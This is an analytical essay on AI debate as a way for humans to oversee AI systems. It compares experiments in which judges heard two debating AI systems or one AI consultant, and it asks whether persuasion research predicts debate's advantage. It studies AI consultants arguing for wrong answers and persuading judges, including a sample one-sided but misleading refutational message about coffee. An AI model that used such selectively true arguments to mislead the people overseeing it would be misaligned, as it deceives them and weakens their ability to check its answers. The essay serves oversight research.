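These two results don't settle whether debate works better than consultancy. The debate judges started 10 points lower, so they had more room to improve. Guessing at random between the two statements would have raised their accuracy to 50%, which accounts for more than half of their 16-point gain. Also, finding that one change was significant and the other wasn't doesn't establish that the two procedures differ. After the procedures, 53 of the 92 debate judges were right, compared with 39 of the 80 consultancy judges. The 95% confidence interval for this 9-point gap runs from about −6 to 24 points, and chance alone would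 produce a gap this large about one time in four.

Two of the other conditions can help. In both, participants read a debate in the same way and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Adding them gives 324 debate judges, whose initial accuracy was much closer to that of the consultancy judges:

| | Consultancy | Debate, main condition | Debate, all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 92 | 324 |
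| Right before | 51% | 41% | 48% |
| Right after | 49% | 58% | 59% |
| Switched to the wrong answer, of those right at first | 44% (18 of 41) | 11% (4 of 38) | 16% (25 of 157) |
| Switched to the right answer, of those wrong at first | 41% (16 of 39) | 35% (19 of 54) | 35% (58 of 167) |

The judges almost certainly did better after reading a debate than before, since 58 people switched to the right answer and only 25 switched to the wrong one. The comparison with consultancy is still uncertain. The gap in final accuracy is now 10 points, with a confidence interval from about −2 to 22. More debates would hardly narrow the interval because only 80 people had a consultancy.

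### What the consultant did to right answers

The last two rows of the table are more informative than the overall accuracies. Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting people who started with the wrong answer, and may have been slightly worse. Its advantage came from people who started with the right answer. After a consultancy, 44% of them gave it up, compared with 11% in the main debate condition and 16% across all three debate conditions. These differences are too large to be due to chance, although they come from a subgroup of an already small sample.

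The two switching rates for consultancy are nearly equal, which suggests that the judges believed the consultant whether or not it was right. Carro and colleagues had the consultant argue for each statement in separate runs. If the sessions were evenly split, about 40 of the 80 judges had a consultant who disagreed with them. There were 34 switches in total. If few judges abandoned an answer that the consultant supported, consultants who disagreed with the judge won about 85% of the time, and whether they were right made almost no difference. In that case, the formula for consultancy predicts accuracy close to 50%.

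Consultancy also raised judges' confidence more than debate did. Average confidence rose by 16 points after a consultancy, from 57 to 73, while accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, confidence rose by 10 points, from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose too. Judges in both experiments were therefore overconfident after hearing a single advisor.

People with the wrong general belief appeared to gain more from debate than people with the right one. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which still left them wrong more often than right, while the other group's rose from 62% to 70%. But the first group had much more room to improve. Final accuracy was 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy in the first group and 12 points higher in the second. Each group had fewer than 50 people per procedure, too few to show whether debate helps one group more than the other.

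Some of debate's advantage may come from its greater length rather than from opposing arguments. The two debaters could each write 100 words per round, for a total of 600, while the consultant could write only 300. Michael and colleagues had avoided this problem by giving the consultant twice the space. On the other hand, consultancy judges could question the consultant, whereas debate judges read a finished debate.

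Pay also differed because the conditions ran as separate studies. Consultancy judges averaged £11.48 an hour, and judges in the main debate condition averaged £16.93. The debate condition with the lowest pay, £10.40 an hour, also had the smallest improvement, from 50.5% to 54.3%. Better-paid judges may have read more carefully. But average hourly pay also depends on how quickly judges finish, and five studies are too few to separate the effect of pay from other differences between them.

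### Confident judges, related claims and groups

Carro and colleagues expected that people who were less sure of their first answer might learn more from a debate. These people improved about 4 points more than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Confidence after the debate was a better guide to accuracy. In the debate and discussion conditions together, 61% of answers were right. Accuracy rose to 74% among answers given with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left 28% of the answers. Someone supervising an AI system could therefore accept the confident verdicts and recheck the others, but about a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

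Another condition tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a related claim. For instance, after reading the debate about American policy in the 1970s, a participant might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Anyone who had learned from the debate that Concorde carried passengers could probably work this out.

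The 89 people in this condition were right about 50.6% of the statements before the debate and 58.4% of the related statements afterwards. Carro and colleagues take the 58.4% as a sign that the benefit carries over, because it is almost the same as the 57.6% in the main debate condition. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two figures runs from −15 to 13 points, which means much of the benefit could have been lost. The interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% that people would get by guessing.

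Carro and colleagues also looked at groups of judges. They sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted each group's majority answer. After the debate, 62.5% of these majorities were right. This is about what arithmetic predicts. If each judge is right with probability *p* and the judges make mistakes independently, the majority of three is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

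With *p* = .586, the accuracy across all three debate conditions, this gives 63%. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the groups' accuracy to 65.3%.

When small groups of judges discussed the debate for 3 to 10 minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A session with a single consultant also made judges more confident without making them more accurate. If several human judges are available, collecting their votes separately seems better than having them discuss the debate.

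### How the two experiments compare

Rahman's team learned more from each participant by using the same people repeatedly, but repeated sessions can change how people judge. Someone who has met several persuasive consultants may become more suspicious of the next one, or faster and better at the task. Carro's team avoided this by using each person once. Their consultancy judges had never dealt with a consultant that might be arguing for a false answer, which could be one reason they gave in so readily.

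The two experiments also involved different kinds of opinion. The COVID-19 judges had lived through the pandemic, and the researchers chose them for their views on it. Participants in the science experiment often had only a hunch, and their initial confidence averaged below 60 out of 100. Neither experiment strictly tests whether debate can correct a firmly held false belief. The COVID-19 sceptics were not necessarily wrong about the claims they judged, and people who guessed wrongly about nuclear fusion had little reason to defend their guess. A stricter test would select people who were both sure and wrong about the exact claim under debate.

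Sources may have helped the honest side in the COVID-19 experiment. Rahman and colleagues found accurate web pages easily but often had to search unreliable sites for misleading ones. A judge in a debate could compare the two sets of sources, while a judge in a consultancy with a dishonest advisor saw only the worse set. This advantage probably exists outside the laboratory too, since true claims about medicine tend to have better sources. The debaters in the science experiment could only make assertions, which may partly explain why their judges reached about 58% accuracy instead of 70%. But those judges also started with lower accuracy and faced a much newer model, which may have been better at defending false statements.

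Neither team's results for AI judges establish how people would respond. After the COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, like the human judges. It was right 78.5% of the time when the researchers told it to play a person with a particular background and beliefs, which the debaters also knew. In the science debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, and by slightly more after consultancies. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier paper by some members of Carro's team, cautions that a model may be a poor substitute for a human judge when prior beliefs matter. A model that keeps a false belief after a debate may only be following the instruction to hold it.

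## Does research on message sidedness predict the advantage of debate?

Messages that answer objections persuade slightly more people than messages that ignore them, and judges who hear two AI systems argue are usually right more often than judges who hear only one. If the same effect explained both findings, persuasion researchers could have predicted the results of AI debate decades ago.

### The case for the analogy

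The best case for the analogy rests on how carefully people think. O'Keefe explains in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* that strong arguments have a larger advantage over weak ones when the audience examines them closely. An objection followed by an answer gives people a reason to examine the arguments closely. If true conclusions tend to have better arguments, closer attention should help them more than false ones. It might not matter much whether the author or an opponent raised the objection.

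O'Keefe adds that a speaker with poor arguments has little reason to encourage close attention to them. A lone advisor can avoid that attention, for instance by changing the subject, but this is harder for a debater, whose opponent wants the judge to look closely. On this view, debate forces speakers to accept the close attention that people choose to invite when they write refutational messages.

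Some evidence suggests that truth is easier to argue for. PsyPost's *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* describes four experiments in which people found messages more persuasive if the writer had meant them to be truthful. These messages also moved beliefs further towards the claim, while false messages often made people believe the claim less. The judges in the COVID-19 experiment likewise followed their consultant more often when it was right.

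### Persuading judges and making them right

The main problem with the analogy is that the two fields count different things as success. As before, let *a* be how often judges follow a right advisor and *b* how often they follow a wrong one. If the advisor is right in a share *q* of sessions, then

$$\text{accuracy} = qa + (1-q)(1-b)$$

Rahman and colleagues report how often judges were right after a consultancy, depending on whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer. Their percentages convert into these counts:

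| Consultant's answer and judge's first answer | Judges who followed a right consultant | Judges who followed a wrong consultant |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 121 of 135 (90%) | 73 of 90 (81%) |
| Different | 62 of 83 (75%) | 71 of 140 (51%) |
| All sessions | 183 of 218 (84%) | 144 of 230 (63%) |

Judges chose the right answer in 269 of 448 sessions (60%), including 183 where the consultant argued for the right answer and 86 where the consultant argued for the wrong one. Consultants persuaded the judge in 327 sessions (73%), which is the result a persuasion researcher would look at. Someone supervising an AI system would look at how often the judges were right.

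Now suppose that a better form of message raises *a* and *b* by the same amount, *d*. Accuracy then changes by

$$qd - (1-q)d = (2q-1)d$$

The effect on accuracy is zero when the advisor is right half the time. Khan and colleagues ran consultancies for both the right and the wrong answer, so their consultants were right exactly half the time, and other teams kept the share close to that. A message form could make consultants in such an experiment much more persuasive without changing accuracy. If the advisor were right 90% of the time, an 8-point gain in persuasiveness would raise accuracy by 6.4 points. Research on messages may therefore apply more to advisors who are usually right than to the consultants in these experiments.

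*a* and *b* rose by about the same amount when Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a consultant to persuade a judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The judge sided with the consultant in 36% of sessions before the training and 50% afterwards, but was no more accurate. If accuracy stayed at the overall figure of 68%, *a* rose from 54% to 68% and *b* from 18% to 32%, so the training helped the consultant as much when it was wrong as when it was right.

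Refutation could even make judges slightly less accurate, because Rahman's judges already followed right consultants 84% of the time, which left wrong consultants more room to improve. If judges' leanings follow a bell curve and refutation moved every judge 0.16 standard deviations towards the consultant's answer (*r* = .08), *a* would rise from 83.9% to about 87.5%, and *b* from 62.6% to about 68.5%. With *q* at one half, accuracy would fall from 60.7% to 59.5%. Khan and colleagues similarly found that added persuasiveness helped wrong consultants most.

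The true answer won 70% of the COVID-19 debates, compared with 84% when a consultant argued for it alone and 37% when a consultant argued against it alone. Adding an opponent therefore lowered the true answer's win rate by 14 points when the consultant was right and raised it by 33 points when the consultant was wrong. An advisor that was right and only wanted to persuade would do better without an opponent. These results are closer to what Chong and Druckman found for competing frames, where each side moves people less if the other side also speaks, than to anything O'Keefe found for refutational messages.

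The same figures show how much debate's advantage depends on how often the consultant is right. With *a* at 84% and *b* at 63%, consultancy would match debate's 70% accuracy if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. Above that, judges would do better with the consultant alone. This assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same when the consultant is right more often. They might not, because judges who know that a consultant is usually right have good reason to trust it more, and would then catch fewer of its errors.

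Sidedness could still affect accuracy if it changed *a* and *b* by different amounts. Testing this would require one-sided and two-sided messages for both true conclusions and their false opposites. No experiment appears to have done this, though a few have done part of it. Weston wrote one-sided and refutational messages both for and against civil defence, but neither side could be scored as correct. The Army's broadcasts reached a conclusion that turned out to be false, but there was no matching pair of broadcasts for the true conclusion. The experiments that PsyPost describes compared true messages with false ones but did not vary sidedness.

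### Who chooses the objections

The author of a two-sided message can pick an objection that is easy to answer. Here is how a consultant could argue for the wrong answer about coffee:

> Coffee does not count towards your daily fluid. Some people point out that a mug of coffee is nearly all water, but in one experiment, six cups raised people's urine output by 41% over a day.

This is a refutational message, and both of its facts are true. It looks balanced, but it leaves out the five days without caffeine. In O'Keefe's review, answering objections made sources more credible on average for political and social subjects, so it could make a wrong advisor more credible too. It might also make the error harder to correct, since McGuire's refutational essays protected students' belief in yearly chest X-rays just as they protected belief in better advice.

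Nobody seems to have tested whether wrong AI advisors gain trust this way. Rahman and colleagues did find that wrong consultants were at least as likely as right ones to use a strategy that the AI classifiers labelled "critical thinking" (20% to 23% of sessions with a wrong consultant, compared with 15% of sessions with a right one). The difference could be due to chance.

If an opponent challenges false claims more often than true ones, a judge can infer that an unchallenged claim is more likely to be true. Suppose half of an advisor's claims are false, and an opponent challenges 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. Out of 100 claims, 45 true ones and 10 false ones go unchallenged, so an unchallenged claim is true 82% of the time. If the advisor writes a message alone, nobody challenges its claims, so each one is still true only half the time. The advisor may refute an objection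 convincingly in that message, but no opponent has checked the facts in the refutation.

Michael and colleagues explain one of their results in a similar way. Human consultants quoted more new material from the story than human debaters did, about 402 characters per round compared with 362, but their judges were right less often. The researchers suggest that judges had no reason to believe a consultant's claims without a quotation, whereas in a debate, a claim became more believable when the opponent failed to refute it.

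Consultancy is also a poor match for a one-sided message. In most of these experiments the judge can ask questions, so a judge who knows an objection can raise it and hear an answer. Consultancy and debate can therefore both contain objections and replies, but they differ in who raises the objections and how much that person knows. For example, a judge who has never heard of the caffeine experiment can't ask about the five days.

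### Two similar effect sizes

After the COVID-19 sessions, 70.1% of debate judges and 60.0% of consultancy judges were right. For two groups of equal size, these percentages convert into a correlation by

$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)}} = \frac{.100}{2\sqrt{.651 \times .349}} \approx .11$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies and *p̄* is their average. This is close to O'Keefe's average of .08 for refutational messages, and it would be easy to conclude that an old effect has turned up in a new setting.

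But many other effects are just as close. The confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18 points for the difference in accuracy corresponds to an *r* of about .02 to .19, and roughly two thirds of the 30 average effects collected by O'Keefe and Hoeken fall in that range. The average *r* is .12 for using humour and .10 for making a stronger threat. Both are nearer to .11 than refutation is, but that is not a reason to think that debate works through humour or threats.

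The *r* of .11 also depends on how often the experimenters had the consultants argue for the right answer. If the consultants had been right 90% of the time, and judges had followed right and wrong consultants as often as they actually did, consultancy accuracy would have been 79%. Compared with 70% for debate, that gives an *r* of about −.11, which favours consultancy by as much as the actual result favours debate. An effect of refutation on agreement does not depend on how often the author is right.

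In other comparisons of debate with consultancy, *r* is about .13 for Khan's human judges, .23 for the AI judges in the same study, and slightly below zero for Michael's judges when GPT-4 argued. All of these values lie within the estimated prediction interval for refutational messages (−.17 to .33). But the interval would also include a result in which debate made judges considerably less accurate, so it predicts hardly anything about debate.

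### Audiences that disagree

The 1949 rule is to use two-sided messages for people who oppose the speaker's conclusion. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. If the sceptics counted as opponents, this difference would be the opposite of what the rule predicts.

But a judge with a sceptical outlook can agree with a consultant about a particular claim. Sceptics and mainstream judges initially disagreed with their consultants about equally often. The consultant argued against the judge's first answer in 107 of 221 sessions with sceptics (48%) and 116 of 227 with mainstream judges (51%).

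The groups did differ in how they treated wrong consultants:

| Judges | Followed a right consultant | Followed a wrong consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 93 of 108 (86%) | 85 of 119 (71%) |
| Sceptical | 90 of 110 (82%) | 59 of 111 (53%) |

If the sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gap in the last column would run from about 6 to 31 points. The true interval is wider because each judge took part in several sessions. Mainstream judges therefore seem to have had more to gain from an opponent who exposed a wrong advisor, which research on sidedness gave no reason to expect.

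Carro and colleagues divide judges into "grounded" and "erroneous" groups, which comes closer to a division by agreement and disagreement. But people's general and specific beliefs matched only 67% of the time, so many judges in the "erroneous" group started with the right answer to the question being debated.

A better test is to sort judges by their first answer to that question. Judges who start with the wrong answer oppose the true conclusion, so the rule implies that they should gain most from hearing both sides. Rahman's published accuracies and the shares of judges who changed their answer imply these results:

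| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, switched to the right answer | 79 of 173 (46%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Right at first, switched to the wrong answer | 85 of 275 (31%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |

Debate did not correct more mistakes than consultancy. Its whole advantage came from people who started out right and stayed right, as in Carro's experiment. Selecting careful judges for the COVID-19 debates may explain part of that advantage, but it would not explain why debate failed to help the people who started out wrong.

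For judges who started with the wrong answer, hearing a correct consultant with no opponent was most effective. These judges switched answers 75% of the time, compared with 45% after a debate. But nobody can ensure that judges hear only correct consultants without already knowing the answers.

Xu and Petty's work on strongly held attitudes suggests a more specific prediction, that the most convinced people should benefit most from hearing their own side acknowledged. Rahman and colleagues divided judges by their confidence in their first answer:

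| Initial confidence | Final accuracy, consultancy | Final accuracy, debate | Wrong at first, switched to right: consultancy | Wrong at first, switched to right: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40%) | 56.4% | 76.7% | 53.6% | 61.5% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 56.3% | 66.7% | 46.5% | 50.0% |
| Strong (70–100%) | 63.4% | 70.7% | 41.9% | 33.3% |

Debate had its smallest advantage among the most confident judges, and those who were confident and wrong changed their minds less often after a debate than after a consultancy. None of the differences in the last two columns is statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence against the prediction. Confidence in an answer about hydroxychloroquine also differs from moral conviction, and a debater who argues for the judge's side isn't expressing the respect for an opposing view that Xu and Petty's messages expressed.

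One result with AI judges looks more like the 1953 experiment in which men seemed to become more partisan after reading a debate. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief. After debates, which present two opposing cases, the model moved closer to its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. After consultancies, which present a single case, the model moved away from its assigned belief, with accuracy falling from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and rising from 11% to 21% when it was false. The changes after debates are small, though, and the model may partly have been following its instructions.

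The other half of the rule, that two-sided messages work better on educated audiences, has no close counterpart in this research. Rahman's team recorded judges' education, but their published models of accuracy don't control for it, though they do control for factors such as politics and experience with language models. O'Keefe had already found that education did not reliably moderate the effect of sidedness. Skill at judging may matter more. In Michael's experiment, the two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time.

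### Raising an objection and answering it

In research on sidedness, raising an objection makes a message more persuasive on average only if the author answers it. If debate works the same way, much of its advantage should come from the replies to objections.

The evidence so far suggests that research on message sidedness does not predict the advantage of debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that replies added at most 2 points in their experiment. They think the judge gained mainly from comparing the two sides' evidence, because one side often had much stronger passages to quote.

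Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that replies didn't help human judges in the earliest experiments either. These experiments show that answering objections isn't enough to make a debate useful. But they can't show what replies would add to a format that works, because Parrish and colleagues had already found that the opening cases alone didn't help.

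Michael's review of mistaken judgments in human debates found that the honest debater had failed to respond to the other side in 21% of them, and that the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could reply, in 25%. These figures are a reason to keep studying whether replies help judges, but the review covered only mistakes. If honest debaters failed to respond just as often in the debates that judges got right, that failure probably wasn't what caused the mistakes.

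The programming experiments by Elasky and colleagues separate raising an objection from answering it. In a preliminary test, the researchers replaced the critic with a second consultant, who wrote and defended a solution without seeing the first consultant's. This worked no better than a single consultant with the larger of two judges, and significantly worse with the smaller one. The comparison differs from Arnesen's because the two consultants didn't have to disagree and both could be wrong. Still, it suggests that a second consultant helps less than a specific objection to the first consultant's solution.

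Removing the later rebuttals changed few verdicts, so the answers to the critic's objections mattered little. In terms of message research, a two-sided message that left the objection unanswered served the judge nearly as well as one that answered it.

An author who leaves an objection unanswered loses some agreement, but the objection can help a judge. Suppose it lowers *a* from 84% to 80% and *b* from 63% to 45%. The advisor is less persuasive in both cases, but with *q* at one half, the judge's accuracy rises from about 61% to about 68%. Debate may therefore have more in common with O'Keefe's negative result for nonrefutational messages than with the positive one for refutational messages. The average of −.05 can't confirm this, because it doesn't show whether objections reduce agreement with false conclusions more than with true ones.

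### Predictions, results and a direct test

| Prediction from research on persuasion | Result with AI advisors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker who deals with objections persuades more people | The true answer won 84% of the time with a right consultant alone and 70% in debates | Not supported, although an opponent's objections differ from the speaker's own |
| The advantage is small, with an *r* of about .08 | About .11 for claims about COVID-19 | Similar, but so are many unrelated effects |
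| People who disagree at the start benefit most | Debate corrected no more wrong answers than consultancy did, but preserved more right ones | Contradicted by two experiments, one with selected judges |
| Educated people benefit most | No published comparison | Untested, and O'Keefe's review gives little reason to expect it |
| Answering an objection works better than only raising it | Replies added at most about 2 points for stories and changed few verdicts on programs | Not supported so far |
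| Each side moves people less when the other side also speaks | Wrong answers won 63% of the time with a wrong consultant alone and 30% in debates | Supported, but the prediction comes from research on competing frames |

A direct test would vary the form of the message and whether the advisor is right in the same experiment. Researchers could take claims with known answers and randomly assign each judge to a right or a wrong advisor in one of three formats:

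- In the one-sided format, the advisor gives only its own case.
- In the refutational format, the advisor gives the same case, raises an objection of its own choosing and answers it.
- In the debate format, the advisor gives the same case, an opponent raises an objection, and the advisor answers it.

Every format should be the same length, with extra supporting material in the one-sided version. Judges shouldn't ask questions, because a question could introduce an objection into the one-sided format. They would give an answer and a confidence rating before and after reading, and then rate how much they trust the advisor.

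The results would provide separate values of *a* and *b* for each format. If Rahman's consultancies behaved like one-sided messages, and refutation simply added an *r* of .08 to persuasion, the results would look roughly like this:

| Format | *a* | *b* | Accuracy if the advisor is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if the advisor is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 84% | 63% | 61% | 79% |
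| Refutational | 88% | 68% | 60% | 82% |
| Debate | 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% |

The analogy would gain support if refutation instead raised *a* clearly more than *b*, making judges more accurate as well as more agreeable. If *b* rose more, refutation would mainly help wrong advisors. The trust ratings would help explain why, particularly if answering an objection earned a wrong advisor as much trust as a right one.

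A fourth format could test how much depends on who chooses the objection. The advisor would write alone but would have to answer the objection that the opponent raised in the matching debate. If judges were nearly as accurate as they were after the debate, a developer could get most of the benefit of debate by having a second model supply objections to a single advisor. If judges did no better than with the ordinary refutational message, the opponent's words would matter more than the choice of objection.

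With about 350 judges per format, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy between 60% and 70%. Detecting a difference between 60% and 65% would take about 1,500 per format. The researchers would also need many claims, with separately written messages for each, because a handful of claims could favour one format by chance. They could bring back half of the judges a week later to hear the best case for the other answer. This would show whether judges misled by an advisor who had answered an objection were harder to correct than judges misled by one who had ignored it.
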